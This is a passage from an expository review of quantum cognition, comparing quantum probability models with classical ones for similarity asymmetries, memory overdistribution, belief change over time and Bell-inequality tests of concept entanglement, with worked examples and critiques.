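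- **China, then Korea:** the projection onto the floor is (0.408, 0.577, 0). Its projection onto the Korea line has length 0.866 × 0.408 = 0.354, so the similarity is 0.354² = 0.125.

Korea is therefore three times as similar to China as China is to Korea. The mental state of someone thinking of Korea is always 30 degrees from the China plane. The state of someone thinking of China could lie anywhere on that plane, and most directions on it are more than 30 degrees from the Korea line.

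### The choice of starting state

In this example, neutrality determines which comparison gets the higher rating if the ratings differ, but not the size of the difference. Some other neutral states make the two similarities equal, and others reduce the similarity of China to Korea to zero. If the model represented each country by a single line, any neutral state would make the two similarities equal.

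Projection order alone doesn't produce the asymmetry either. Yearsley and colleagues point out that the two similarities are always equal if the starting state is an even mixture of all directions. In the example, both would be 0.25. A person in this state would be twice as likely to think of China as of Korea. That seems reasonable for someone who knows more about China, but the model has to assume otherwise to produce the asymmetry.

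Yearsley and colleagues, one of whom helped design the model, acknowledge its other weaknesses. The model requires the state to be neutral before the comparison, but a modeller could require it to be neutral afterwards instead. The formula would then have the same form with the projections reversed, and would predict the opposite asymmetry.

The model also has trouble when one thing is more typical or familiar than the other. People tend to rate a less typical thing as more similar to a typical one than the reverse. Suppose that a robin has a 0.8 chance of coming to mind and a penguin 0.3, that a single line represents each, and that the chance of passing from one to the other is 0.5 in either direction. The model then gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for the similarity of the robin to the penguin and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for that of the penguin to the robin, whereas people would tend to rate the second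 as higher.

### Feature matching and other rivals

Tversky had his own explanation, in which people compare lists of features. Shared features raise similarity and features that only one thing has lower it, with more weight on those of the thing mentioned first. Suppose that Korea and China share six features, and that people can name two others for Korea and ten for China. If each unshared feature costs 0.5 for the country mentioned first and 0.2 for the other, then:

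Korea to China: 6 − (0.5 × 2) − (0.2 × 10) = 3

China to Korea: 6 − (0.5 × 10) − (0.2 × 2) = 0.6

Quantum modellers object that Tversky had to choose these weights to get the right result. He did, but quantum modellers also have to choose a neutral starting state and apply it before the comparison, so neither model produces the asymmetry from its basic structure alone.

Distance models can also produce the asymmetry if they include another factor, the simplest being a multiplier that depends on the direction of the comparison. In Krumhansl's model, things seem further apart in crowded regions of the mental space. Pothos, Trueblood and colleagues note in their 2018 draft review that this explanation works only if China resembles more countries than Korea does, whereas a rival model by Ashby and Perrin works only if the reverse is true. Asking people to compare both China and Korea with many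 other countries could show which assumption is right.

Walter Kintsch suggested representing greater knowledge with a longer arrow instead of a larger subspace. Pothos and Busemeyer reply that an arrow's length doesn't indicate what a person knows, while the dimensions of a subspace can stand for groups of features. But their explanation of the Korea and China ratings uses only the number of dimensions, which doesn't indicate what a person knows either.

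In another of Tversky's examples, Cuba resembled Russia in politics and Jamaica in location, but Russia and Jamaica had little in common. This is hard to represent if similarity is treated as distance, because two points that are both close to a third cannot be very far apart. In the quantum model, Cuba's line could lie halfway between perpendicular lines for Russia and Jamaica. Apart from a factor for the neutral state, similarity is then cos² 45° = 0.5 for each pair that includes Cuba and 0 for Russia and Jamaica. But people who think about politics in one comparison and location in the next would give the same answers without any quantum structure.

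Pothos and Trueblood (2015), in *Structured representations in a quantum probability model of similarity*, extend the model to things with parts. Two women with black hair seem more alike than a woman with black hair and a woman with black shoes. The extended model gives each part its own perpendicular direction, so a shared colour can add to similarity only when it is on the same part. A feature model produces the same result by listing "black hair" as a feature instead of "black".

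### Comparisons in context

Tversky also reported that how similar people judge two countries to be depends on the other options. When asked whether Hungary, Poland or Sweden was most similar to Austria, people usually chose Sweden. When the options were Hungary, Sweden and Norway, they usually chose Hungary. He proposed that seeing Hungary and Poland together made people think of Eastern Europe, so Austria and Sweden seemed alike because neither belonged to it.

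The quantum model accounts for this by assuming that people think of the other options before each comparison. Suppose that Austria's line lies midway between Hungary's and Sweden's, 30 degrees from each, and that Poland shares Hungary's line. To evaluate Sweden, a person thinks of Hungary and Poland, then Sweden, then Austria. Moving between Hungary and Poland loses no length, so the result is 1 × cos² 60° × cos² 30° = 0.19. To evaluate Hungary, the person first thinks of Poland and Sweden, which are far apart, and the result averages 0.12 over the two possible orders. Sweden is therefore judged most similar to Austria. If Norway replaces Poland and shares Sweden's line, the figures reverse and Hungary is judged most similar.

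Tversky's result may have a simpler cause. Suppose that 55 people in 100 think Austria belongs with Hungary and Poland, and 45 think it belongs with Sweden and Norway. If the options are Hungary, Poland and Sweden, the 55 might split 35 to 20 between Hungary and Poland, making Sweden the most popular choice with 45. If Norway replaces Poland, the 45 split between Sweden and Norway, and Hungary becomes the most popular choice with 55, even though nobody has changed their view of the countries.

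Tversky reported the context effect with other materials, but later researchers have rarely replicated it. Yearsley and colleagues accept that it may be fragile, or an artefact of his method. They also say the quantum explanation is harder to justify for the context effect than for asymmetry. Researchers could assess this explanation more easily if they first measured how similar the options are to one another, then used the model to predict which sets would show the effect.

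### Remembering a word in two places

Memory researchers have found a pattern much like the errors people make about "or". In one kind of experiment, people study two lists of words, with no word on both. They then answer one of three questions about each test word: was it on list 1, was it on list 2, or was it on either list? The yes rates for the first two questions should add up to the rate for the third, but they usually add up to more, which researchers call overdistribution. Nobody has to contradict themselves to produce this excess, because it appears when researchers combine answers from many people and words.

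Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna described overdistribution in 2008, in experiments where people studied a single set of items. The test included studied items, such as "sofa", and new ones with a related meaning, such as "couch". Participants were told to accept only studied items, only related new ones, or both kinds. *Quantum Model for Conjoint Recognition* (Busemeyer and Trueblood, 2010) reports that overdistribution appeared in 104 of 116 sets of results for studied items, with an average excess of 0.18 after a correction for guessing. For related new items, it appeared in 148 of 165 sets, with an average excess of 0.13.

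Bialer and Brainerd (2025), in *Deep distortions in faces and places*, found the same pattern in everyday knowledge. They showed 118 students pictures of famous faces with a right name, a wrong name or a choice of two names, and asked whether the statement was true. Another 120 students did the same with photographs of places around their campus. The table compares these results with an extreme case from the word experiments and with a set of AI-generated faces that had invented names:

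| Material | First answer | Second answer | Sum | "Either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related new items, extreme case | Studied: 0.52 | Related: 0.68 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| Famous faces | Right name: 0.61 | Wrong name: 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Campus places | Right name: 0.71 | Wrong name: 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| AI-generated faces | Invented name: 0.31 | Another invented name: 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

### Gist and superposition

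Brainerd and Reyna explain the effect with fuzzy-trace theory, which is not a quantum theory. It holds that people store both a verbatim trace of an event's exact details and a gist trace of its meaning. Someone who retrieves the verbatim trace of "sofa" remembers studying that word. Someone who retrieves only the gist trace remembers studying something of that kind, so they say yes both when asked if "sofa" was studied and when asked if it is a new word related to the studied ones.

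Suppose that people retrieve the verbatim trace of a studied word 40% of the time, only its gist 30% of the time, and neither 30% of the time. They will call it studied with probability 0.7, related but new with probability 0.3, and one or the other with probability 0.7. The first two probabilities sum to 1.0, which exceeds the third by 0.3, the chance of retrieving only the gist.

Brainerd, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Episodic memory does not add up*, turned this theory into a quantum model. Before the question, memory is in a superposition of three perpendicular directions, for verbatim, gist and neither. The answer "studied" is represented by the plane containing the verbatim and gist directions, "related" by the gist line, and "unrelated" by the line for neither. With the same chances as before, the three yes rates are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.3 because gist counts towards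 both "studied" and "related".

Brainerd and colleagues confirmed that such totals exceed 1, both for related words and for words from two lists. The excess also grew under conditions that should make people rely more on gist, such as a delay before the test. But the model doesn't need superposition to predict these results, because all three questions are compatible. An ordinary model in which a person retrieves a verbatim memory, a gist memory or neither, with the same probabilities, makes the same predictions.

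Busemeyer and Trueblood make fuller use of quantum theory by treating the verbatim and gist questions as incompatible. In their model, people asked whether a word is studied or related check its gist first, and its verbatim details only if that fails. The excess is then the probability of "gist, then verbatim" plus an interference term.

If the state and the two yes lines lie in a plane, the two separate yes rates allow only two values for the "either" rate. For the extreme case in the table, these are 0.69 and 0.99, depending on whether the yes lines lie on the same side of the state. The first is very close to the observed 0.70. But fuzzy-trace theory does almost as well, because without guessing it predicts an "either" rate equal to the larger of the two separate rates, 0.68.

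### Guessing as a classical explanation

Kellen, Singmann and Klauer (2014), in *Modeling Source-Memory Overdistribution*, argue that traditional models of memory can explain the effect for words from two lists. In these models, people who do not remember where they saw a word guess. A simplified version, for a word from list 1, shows how this works:

| What the person remembers | Share | Yes to "list 1?" | Yes to "list 2?" | Yes to "either?" |
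|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word and its list | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The word but not its list | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Overall yes rate | | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

The first two rates add up to 0.94, an excess of 0.15, because people who are unsure of the list tend to say yes whichever list the question mentions. Fuzzy-trace theory differs mainly in the second row, where people who remember only the gist always say yes.

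Kellen and colleagues reanalysed earlier data, including Brainerd's, and found no reason to reject the traditional models. In two new experiments, one of those models fitted the data better than the other candidates. They concluded that overdistribution of this kind comes from guessing.

The results for the AI-generated faces also suggest that guessing matters. The students could not have remembered these people, yet their two separate yes rates added up to about 1.6 times the "either" rate, the same ratio as for the famous faces. There were only ten such images, and Bialer and Brainerd's further analysis traced the effect for real faces and places to gist. Still, the effect doesn't require a memory of the person shown.

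Bialer and Brainerd argue against another classical explanation, in which people say yes whenever a single feeling of familiarity is strong enough. If that were so, faces whose right names were accepted more often should also have had their wrong names accepted more often, but the correlations were close to zero. Students who accepted one wrong name more often also accepted the other more often, with a correlation of 0.67, which a general tendency to say yes would produce.

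### Whether any result separates the accounts

No result has clearly distinguished between explanations based on gist, guessing and superposition. In 2017 Trueblood and Hemmer compared a newer quantum model, which treats the questions as incompatible, with the classical model based on fuzzy-trace theory. According to the 2018 draft review, the quantum model did better on Trueblood and Hemmer's new experiment. The classical model came out ahead in the comparison on Kellen and colleagues' data, although the two models fitted those data about equally well. The comparison did not include the guessing model that Kellen and colleagues had found best.

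Fining people for each wrong "yes" could help to distinguish gist from guessing. They should then guess "yes" less often, so overdistribution should shrink sharply if guessing is the main cause, and less if it comes from misleading gist memories.

Asking two questions about the same word would test the quantum account more directly. In the extreme case, people said "related" with probability 0.68 and "either" with probability 0.70. In Busemeyer and Trueblood's model, "not related, then studied" therefore has probability 0.02. The projection for "studied" is the sum of two arrows, one for each answer to the gist question, so its length cannot exceed their combined length:

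√0.52 ≤ √P(related, then studied) + √0.02

This makes the probability of "related, then studied" at least 0.34, however many dimensions the model has. The model predicts that about half of those who had just called a word new but related would call it studied if asked immediately afterwards, even though they knew it couldn't be both. If hardly anyone did, the model could fit the result only by adding a separate memory for past answers, which other quantum models include to explain why people repeat their answers.

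## How judgments change over time

A juror becomes more or less convinced of a defendant's guilt as the evidence comes in. Quantum cognition assumes that the juror's state of mind rotates between questions. Most classical models assume instead that the juror has one definite level of belief at every moment, which rises or falls over time, and that the juror reports this level when asked.

In *Temporal oscillations in preference strength provide evidence for an open system model*, Kvam, Busemeyer and Pleskac (2021) compare the two pictures to sand and water in a box, with a wind blowing towards one end. The sand piles up at that end and stays there, while the water hits the end and keeps sloshing back and forth.

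### Settling or swinging

Busemeyer, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Application of Quantum—Markov Open System Models to Human Cognition and Decision*, set the two equations of change side by side:

Markov: dφ/dt = Kφ

Quantum: dψ/dt = −iHψ

In the Markov equation, φ lists the probability of being at each level of belief, and the matrix K gives the rates at which people move between levels. In the quantum equation, ψ lists an amplitude for each level. The amplitudes are the coordinates of the state vector, and the squared size of each one is the probability of that level. The matrix H gives the rates at which amplitude passes between levels, and i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians call the resulting rotation of the state vector unitary.

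Suppose there are only two levels, "yes" and "no", and a person starts at "no". If people switch in either direction at rate r, the Markov equation gives P(yes) = (1 − e^(−2rt))/2. If H links the two levels at rate h, the quantum equation gives P(yes) = sin²(ht). The table sets r at 0.92 per hour and h at 90 degrees per hour:

| Hours | Markov P(yes) | Quantum P(yes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
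| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0 |

The probability of yes settles at one half in the Markov model but keeps oscillating in the quantum model. The quantum column matches the earlier example of a state that turns through 90 degrees in an hour, where an extra question halfway lowers the final probability of yes from 1 to 0.5. In the Markov model, the extra question doesn't change the final probability. After half an hour, 70% of people are still at "no" and 30% have moved to "yes". In the next half hour, 30% of each group switch, so the probability of yes after an hour is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, whether or not the question is asked.

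Models of real experiments have about a hundred levels. They usually have one parameter for how strongly the evidence pushes belief in one direction (drift) and another for how fast belief spreads (diffusion).

### A choice followed by a confidence rating

In 2015 Kvam, Pleskac, Yu and Busemeyer tested whether making a choice changes later confidence. Nine people each completed more than 2,500 trials watching a cloud of moving dots. Most of the dots moved at random, but between 2% and 16% drifted together to the left or right. A tone sounded half a second into each trial. In some blocks of trials people then chose a direction, and in others they pressed a button fixed in advance, which required a movement but no decision. The dots kept moving, and up to 1.5 seconds later people rated their confidence from 0 (certainly left) to 100 (certainly right).

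A Markov model predicts the same spread of ratings in both conditions once people who chose left and people who chose right are pooled. Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac (2019) point out in *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* that this holds even if people process the dots differently after the tone, as long as the difference doesn't depend on whether they made a choice.

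In the quantum model, choosing "left" projects the state onto the lower half of the confidence scale. The choice would not affect a rating given immediately afterwards, because the rating is a position on the same scale. It affects a later rating only if the dots keep changing the state after the choice, because the choice has removed the interference between the two halves.

Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac report in *Comparison of Markov versus quantum dynamical models of human decision making* that choosing made later confidence ratings less extreme and more accurate. Six of the nine participants showed the effect individually. The other three showed no clear sign of using the dots after the tone, and the quantum model also predicts no effect when those dots aren't used. The statistical comparison favored the quantum model for seven participants according to the 2019 paper, but for all nine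 according to the later review.

Bolstering, the tendency to become more confident in something after choosing it, is the obvious classical explanation, but it should make ratings more extreme, and they became less so. Decay, in which old evidence fades, doesn't explain the difference either, because it would affect both conditions equally. Choosing would have to speed up the decay or make people pay less attention to the dots that followed. In the 2015 study, the quantum model did better than Markov models adjusted to produce an effect of choice. These results rule out models in which a choice only reports a belief, and are evidence against several in which it also affects later ratings. But the comparison used nine people, and the researchers who proposed the quantum model also designed the models it was compared with.

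*On the use of discrete-time quantum walks in decision theory* calls it somewhat artificial for the model to treat a left-or-right choice and a confidence rating as measurements on one scale. The objection matters because the model's prediction of no effect when people stop processing the dots depends on that single scale. If choice and confidence had separate, incompatible scales, the three participants who showed no effect would be harder to explain.

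### Two confidence ratings

In the 2019 experiment, 11 people rated their confidence twice instead of making a choice first. Busemeyer and colleagues compared ratings given after 1.5 seconds with and without an earlier rating at half a second. These ratings differed significantly only for the hardest displays, in which 2% of the dots drifted together. With four levels of difficulty, about a fifth of experiments would produce at least one such result by chance.

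Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that a rating may collapse the state less effectively than a choice does, but their model gives no reason to expect this. A rating picks out a narrower part of the scale than a choice of "left" or "right" does, so projection should disturb the state at least as much after a rating as after a choice.

The experiment also tested how well each model predicted new data. Busemeyer and colleagues fitted the models to ratings at two pairs of times, then predicted the ratings at a third pair, 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. These are the averages for the hardest displays, with the scale divided into thirds:

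| Pair of ratings | Observed | Simple Markov | Quantum | Markov with variable drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the same third | 75% | 54% | 70% | 76% |
| One in the top third, one in the bottom | 12% | 5% | 7% | 2% |

The simple Markov model did badly because it predicted too many ratings near the middle. In the version with variable drift, the dots shift belief more strongly on some trials than on others, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Variable drift is common in classical models and adds one parameter. With this change, the Markov model predicted ratings better than the quantum model when 8% or 16% of the dots moved together, and worse when 2% or 4% did.

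For the hardest displays, the quantum model came closer to the number of people whose ratings jumped from one end of the scale to the other. But such jumps would also result from occasional careless ratings, which none of the three models allowed for.

### Preferences that swing

If people have longer to think, the swings themselves should appear in their judgments. Kvam and colleagues looked for them in preferences between restaurant gift cards, using data from 105 students. The cards differed in value, star rating, the price of a meal and distance from campus. After five seconds, one group chose a card and another clicked a mouse button as instructed. Between 3 and 45 seconds later, the students rated how strongly they preferred one card over the other, from 0 to 30 points in favor of either card.

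Average strength rose and fell as the delay increased, varying by 5.3 points among students who had not chosen and by 3.5 among those who had. Compared with the others, students who had chosen gave ratings that were 1.25 points weaker at 9 seconds and 1.70 points stronger at 18 seconds. A second experiment, in which 62 people compared gambles for money, also found differences in both directions, but the largest was only 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

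If the swings are real, the results count against the usual Markov model, which predicts a steady approach to the preferred option with or without a choice. But the evidence for regular swings is weaker than it looks. To detect them in the gift-card ratings, Kvam and colleagues fitted a curve with six coefficients to averages at six delays. Such a curve can pass through any six points, so the fit can show that the averages were uneven but not that they follow a repeating wave.

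The results for the gambles, which covered many more delays, give mixed support to the claim that choosing makes the swings smaller. The fitted curves suggest slightly larger swings without a choice, but by another estimate in the same paper, average strength varied by 1.07 points after a choice and only 0.56 without one.

Attention switching could make average preference swing over time without quantum theory. Suppose that people have a strong preference when they think about a card's value and a weak one when they think about distance. Everyone starts with value, and every ten seconds each person has a 90% chance of switching to the other feature. The share thinking about value goes from 100% to 10%, then 82%, 24% and 70%, so average preference swings and gradually settles.

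Kvam and colleagues reply that attention switching does not predict how many switches occur or when, or explain why different people should switch at the same times or why an earlier choice should matter. This is a fair criticism of a model that adds switches wherever they improve the fit to the data. However, the timing of the quantum model's swings also comes from rates fitted to the ratings. Listing the cards' features in a different order for different people could help distinguish the two explanations. If attention causes the swings and people read down the list, the timing of the swings should change with the order.

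### How questions slow a change of opinion

If each answer projects a person's mental state, asking the same question often should slow changes of opinion. Physicists call the corresponding prediction about particles the quantum Zeno effect, after Zeno's paradox of an arrow that never moves.

Yearsley and Pothos (2016), in *Zeno's paradox in decision making*, tested it with a story about Smith, whose flatmate had died from an overdose of sleeping pills. Most participants initially thought Smith innocent, and the analysis included only them. Participants then read 12 weak pieces of evidence against him, such as an earlier conviction for assault. Some judged his guilt only at the end, while others also judged it after every one, two, three, four or six pieces.

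Suppose the evidence would turn the state through an angle γ if nobody asked for a judgment along the way. With N evenly spaced judgments, the state turns through γ/N before each one. An answer of "innocent" returns it to the "innocent" line, and the turn begins again. The probability of answering "innocent" every time is therefore

(cos²(γ/N))^N

For large N this is roughly 1 − γ²/N, which approaches 1. Under constant questioning, opinion would never change.

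People sometimes give an answer they don't mean, and later evidence may carry less weight, so Yearsley and Pothos added parameters for both. They estimated these from each person's first judgment after seeing some evidence, then used the same values to predict the effect of repeated judgments. They also built a Bayesian model with the same error rate, in which judgments do not affect belief. The table compares the simple formula for a turn of 45 degrees with what the two models give for the fitted values from the first experiment:

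| Judgments | Simple formula | Quantum model | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 73% | 55% | 49% |
| 3 | 81% | 61% | 47% |
| 4 | 86% | 64% | 46% |
| 6 | 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 12 | 95% | 61% | 36% |

The Bayesian figures fall because each judgment is another chance to make a mistake. With an error rate of 3%, someone who remained sure of Smith's innocence would answer "innocent" 12 times in a row with probability 0.97¹² = 0.69. In the quantum model, the Zeno effect outweighs these mistakes until the judgments become very frequent.

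The first experiment, with 425 people, followed the quantum pattern. The share of people who never changed their answer generally rose with the number of judgments, but dipped at the highest number. In *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating*, a shorter account of that experiment, Yearsley and Pothos (2016) calculate that the data favour the quantum model over the Bayesian one by a factor of 340,000.

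A second experiment with different participants also favoured the quantum model, although an extra judgment made people more likely to change their minds, not less. The quantum model allows for this because evidence had lost its influence faster in that group, and a judgment restores the influence of the evidence that follows.

This is stronger evidence than a flexible fit to the final results would be, because the model had no parameter left to adjust for the effect of repeated judgments. The first step was less strict, since Yearsley and Pothos estimated three parameters from five averages in the first experiment, after setting aside a sixth average as an outlier.

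The Bayesian model is also a weak comparison, because it assumes that making a judgment has no effect on later beliefs. Participants had to justify every answer in writing and then saw a reminder of it, which would encourage anyone to stay consistent. Yearsley and Pothos accept that a classical model with memory could reproduce the results, but say it would need two special features: each judgment would have to cancel the effect of earlier evidence, and small amounts of evidence would need to have disproportionately little effect on beliefs. In the simple formula, 12 times as much evidence makes a change of answer more than 100 times as likely.

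Both features follow from the ordinary psychological assumption that people switch to "guilty" only if the evidence since their last answer passes a personal limit. On this assumption, they have already explained away everything before that answer. If 50% of people have a limit below 12 pieces of evidence and 20% have one below six, then after 12 pieces, 50% will still say "innocent" if asked only at the end, but 80% will if they were also asked halfway.

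Under the simple quantum formula, the chance of changing is the same at both of those judgments. In the classical account, hardly anyone who did not change at the first should change at the second, because equally strong evidence already did not change their minds.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether belief swings back by itself. Yearsley and Pothos call rotation an approximation that works only while the state is far from "guilty". If the state rotated past "guilty", further evidence of guilt would make people more likely to think Smith innocent.

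### Ambiguous figures

Perception can change without any change in the evidence. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to face one way and then, after a few seconds, the other. Atmanspacher, Filk and Römer proposed in 2004 that a version of the Zeno effect occurs when people view such figures.

Atmanspacher and Filk later suggested a test, which *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis* describes. People would report the cube's orientation at two of three times, with different pairs of times in different conditions. If the cube always has a definite orientation for the viewer, and reporting it changes nothing, the probabilities that the two reports differ must satisfy

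p₁₂ + p₂₃ ≥ p₁₃

The rule holds because an orientation that differs between the first and third times must have changed before or after the second. A state that rotates by 30 degrees in each interval breaks the rule, because p₁₂ and p₂₃ are both sin² 30° = 0.25, while p₁₃ is sin² 60° = 0.75, which is more than their sum.

The rule is the temporal Bell inequality mentioned earlier, which classical models can also violate if answering changes the state. There is also little evidence for a violation. Busemeyer and colleagues describe Atmanspacher's evidence as preliminary. They also say they originally designed their experiment with two confidence ratings to test the same inequality, but the results were inconclusive.

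### Mixing quantum and Markov change

A state that only rotates never settles, and a model with rotation alone did not reproduce the gradual strengthening of preferences in the gamble experiment. Kvam and colleagues therefore used an open-system model, which combines rotation with a Markov process. In this model, contact with the surroundings gradually removes the state's capacity for interference. In psychology, the surroundings might be other thoughts or distractions.

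The model replaces the state vector with a density matrix, ρ, which has a row and a column for each level of belief. The entries on its diagonal are the probabilities of the levels, and the other entries determine how the levels can interfere. The matrix changes according to

dρ/dt = −i(1 − w)(Hρ − ρH) + wL(ρ)

where the first part is rotation and L(ρ) supplies the Markov part. A weight w of 0 gives pure rotation, and a weight of 1 removes it.

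In the two-level example, suppose that contact with the surroundings halves the size of the swing every hour. The probability of yes is then 0.75 after one hour, 0.375 after two and 0.56 after three, and it gradually settles at 0.5. An early question can still change later answers, but its influence fades.

The mixed model fitted both of Kvam and colleagues' experiments better than either pure model, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. But it has six parameters, while each pure model has three, and the gift-card experiment supplied only 12 averages to fit. The estimated Markov weight was 0.23 for gift cards and 0.64 for gambles. Weights between 0 and 1 do not show that thought is partly quantum, because the comparison included no classical model with attention switching or with choices that change later thinking.

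Decision times provide another reason for mixing. In a Markov model, people decide when their belief reaches a threshold. A quantum state has no definite level of belief to compare with a threshold, so the modeller has to assume that the mind repeatedly checks whether it is ready to answer. Busemeyer, Wang and Townsend (2006), in *Quantum dynamics of human decision-making*, compared such a model with a Markov model, and the Markov model did slightly better. Their quantum model had checks every ten milliseconds. This rate is an important assumption, because the Zeno effect would slow the decision if checks were frequent enough.

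In *Response Time Distributions in Partially-Coherent Quantum Walk Models for Simple Decision Tasks*, Fuss and Navarro developed quantum models that lose some of their interference over time. According to the review by Busemeyer and colleagues, a model of this type fitted decision times in one perception experiment better than a simple classical model.

The added flexibility makes open-system models harder to refute. A modeller can lower w if belief swings and raise it if belief settles. The modeller must also choose how to build the Markov part. As Busemeyer and colleagues explain, one choice reproduces the standard Markov model exactly when w is 1, but can produce impossible probabilities when w is lower. Another keeps the probabilities valid but makes the process run at a different speed.

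The theory does not yet determine w for a new task. Researchers could still test a mixed model by estimating its parameters from ratings in the first 20 seconds and then predicting the size and timing of any later swings. They could compare its predictions with those of a classical model of shifting attention fitted to the same ratings.

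## Bell inequalities and tests that could rule out classical models

The last of the five assumptions, that a mental state covering two things might not split into a separate state for each, can only be tested with several pairs of questions. Bell inequalities provide such tests. The physicist John Bell derived the first in 1964. Most psychologists use the Bell-CHSH inequality, which John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969.

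### Four pairs of questions

Suppose a researcher shows people two pictures. A and A′ are yes-no questions about the first picture, and B and B′ are yes-no questions about the second. Each person answers one question about each picture, so there are four possible pairs. Score a yes as +1 and a no as −1, and multiply the two scores. The product is +1 if the answers match and −1 if they differ. Write E(AB) for the average product among people who were asked A and B, and combine the four averages as follows:

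S = E(A′B′) + E(A′B) + E(AB′) − E(AB)

Now suppose that everyone has an answer ready for all four questions, and that no answer depends on which other question comes with it. For any one person, the same combination of products is

A′(B′ + B) + A(B′ − B)

There are 16 possible sets of answers, and each row of this table covers four of them:

| B | B′ | A′(B′ + B) | A(B′ − B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
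| +1 | +1 | 2A′ | 0 | 2 or −2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −2A | 2 or −2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 2A | 2 or −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −2A′ | 0 | 2 or −2 |

The total is always 2 or −2, so the average over any population lies between those values. If the researcher assigns people to the four pairs at random, S must also lie between −2 and 2, apart from sampling error. The limit still holds if people answer partly by chance, because a person who answers at random is equivalent to a mixture of people with fixed answers. It is also the same whichever of the four averages has the minus sign.

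Conversely, Arthur Fine proved in 1982 that a classical model of this kind exists whenever all the versions of the inequality hold and the data satisfy no-signalling (Broom, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Bell non-locality in the presence of signaling*). No-signalling means that the share of people who say yes to a question is the same whichever other question comes with it.

### The quantum limit

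An entangled state can produce a value above 2. In the earlier example of judgments about two very similar friends, only the yes-yes and no-no coordinates are above zero. If those coordinates are equal, the chance that two answers match is cos² of the angle between their yes lines, so the average product is the cosine of twice that angle.

If the yes lines for A, B′, A′ and B are at 0, 22.5, 45 and 67.5 degrees, the lines in the pairs A and B′, A′ and B′, and A′ and B are 22.5 degrees apart. The answers in each of these pairs match 85% of the time, and their average product is 0.707. A and B are 67.5 degrees apart, so their answers match 15% of the time and their average product is −0.707. Subtracting this average from the sum of the other three gives S = 4 × 0.707 = 2√2, or about 2.83. No-signalling also holds, because half the answers to each question are yes, whichever question is asked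 with it.

No quantum state can do better. To see why, replace each question with a matrix that multiplies arrows on its yes line by +1 and arrows on its no line by −1. The square of the whole combination works out as

4 + (A′A − AA′)(BB′ − B′B)

Each bracket has size at most 2, so the square is at most 8 and S is at most 2√2, a limit physicists call the Tsirelson bound. Arithmetic alone would allow S to reach 4. If the two questions about either friend are compatible, one bracket is zero and the limit drops to 2. A violation therefore requires an incompatible pair of questions about each friend, as well as an entangled state.

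### "The Animal Acts"

In 2011 Aerts and Sozzo looked for entanglement in the phrase "The Animal Acts", where "acts" meant making a sound. Participants chose an animal and a sound that together made a good example of the phrase. The animal pairs were horse or bear (A) and tiger or cat (A′), and the sound pairs were growls or whinnies (B) and snorts or meows (B′). Given A and B, for example, they chose between "the horse growls", "the horse whinnies", "the bear growls" and "the bear whinnies".

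S was 2.42 when the first option in each list was scored as +1. *Entanglement in Cognition violating Bell Inequalities Beyond Cirel'son's Bound* (2021) reports a repeat of the test that gave 2.79, just below the quantum limit. *Entanglement Zoo II* (2013) fits a quantum model to the original data and treats the violation as a sign of genuine entanglement between the concepts "animal" and "acts".

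But the original data do not satisfy no-signalling. Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017), in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, point out that 86% of people chose the tiger over the cat when the sounds were growls and whinnies, but only 23% did when the sounds were snorts and meows. More people chose the cat in the second case because cats meow. The classical limit of 2 assumes that the answer to A′ (tiger or cat) is the same whichever pair of sounds is offered, and here it wasn't.

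Ordinary knowledge about animals could produce an even larger violation. Suppose everyone picks the most natural combination each time: "the horse whinnies", "the tiger growls", "the horse snorts" and "the cat meows". The products are −1, +1, +1 and +1, so S is 4, which is more than any entangled state allows. These choices are completely predictable, and people only need to look at both lists to make them.

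A later experiment by the Brussels group found smaller shifts. Participants chose pairs of compass points as examples of "two different wind directions". The figures that Tull and Ozawa reproduce give an S of about 2.48. However, the share of participants choosing north-east over south-west was 38% when the other choice was between north and south, and 55% when it was between east and west.

Gallus, Pothos and colleagues (2023), in *Bell correlations outside physics*, show how easily S can exceed 2 when nobody controls the questions. They used daily share prices, treating the size of a price change (above or below 1%) as the question and its direction as the answer. S exceeded 2 for some pairs of companies, and it can also do so in a standard bell-curve model of two correlated quantities. The usual limit doesn't apply because no experimenter assigns the size of a price change at random.

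### One question or two?

Aerts replied to the signalling objection in 2014. According to Tull and Ozawa, he argued that stable shares would prove that no signal had passed between the two choices, but that unstable shares don't prove that one had. Aerts and Sozzo, of the Brussels group, offer another explanation for the shifts, "entangled measurements", in which choosing an animal and a sound is a single act applied to the whole phrase. *Turing Video-based Cognitive Tests to Handle Entangled Concepts* (2024) adds that combining the concepts creates meaning that neither has alone, and that entanglement captures it.

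Describing the task as a single choice is reasonable, since few people would pick a sound without thinking of the animal. This description removes the reason for using a Bell inequality, because if each of the four tasks is a separate question about the whole phrase, a classical model can also give each one its own set of probabilities. Tull and Ozawa note that no theorem like Bell's rules out such models.

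Signalling is also a problem for the usual quantum model. *On Applicability of Quantum Formalism to Model Decision Making* notes that quantum theory's standard rule for asking two compatible questions together implies no-signalling, so the rule may not apply to these experiments with people. Physicists who find signalling in their data suspect a fault in the apparatus, because their theory forbids it. *Classical (Local and Contextual) Probability Model for Bohm–Bell Type Experiments* observes that psychologists have no comparable theory, so they can't tell whether signalling comes from poor experimental design or is a basic feature of human judgment.

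### Subtracting direct influence

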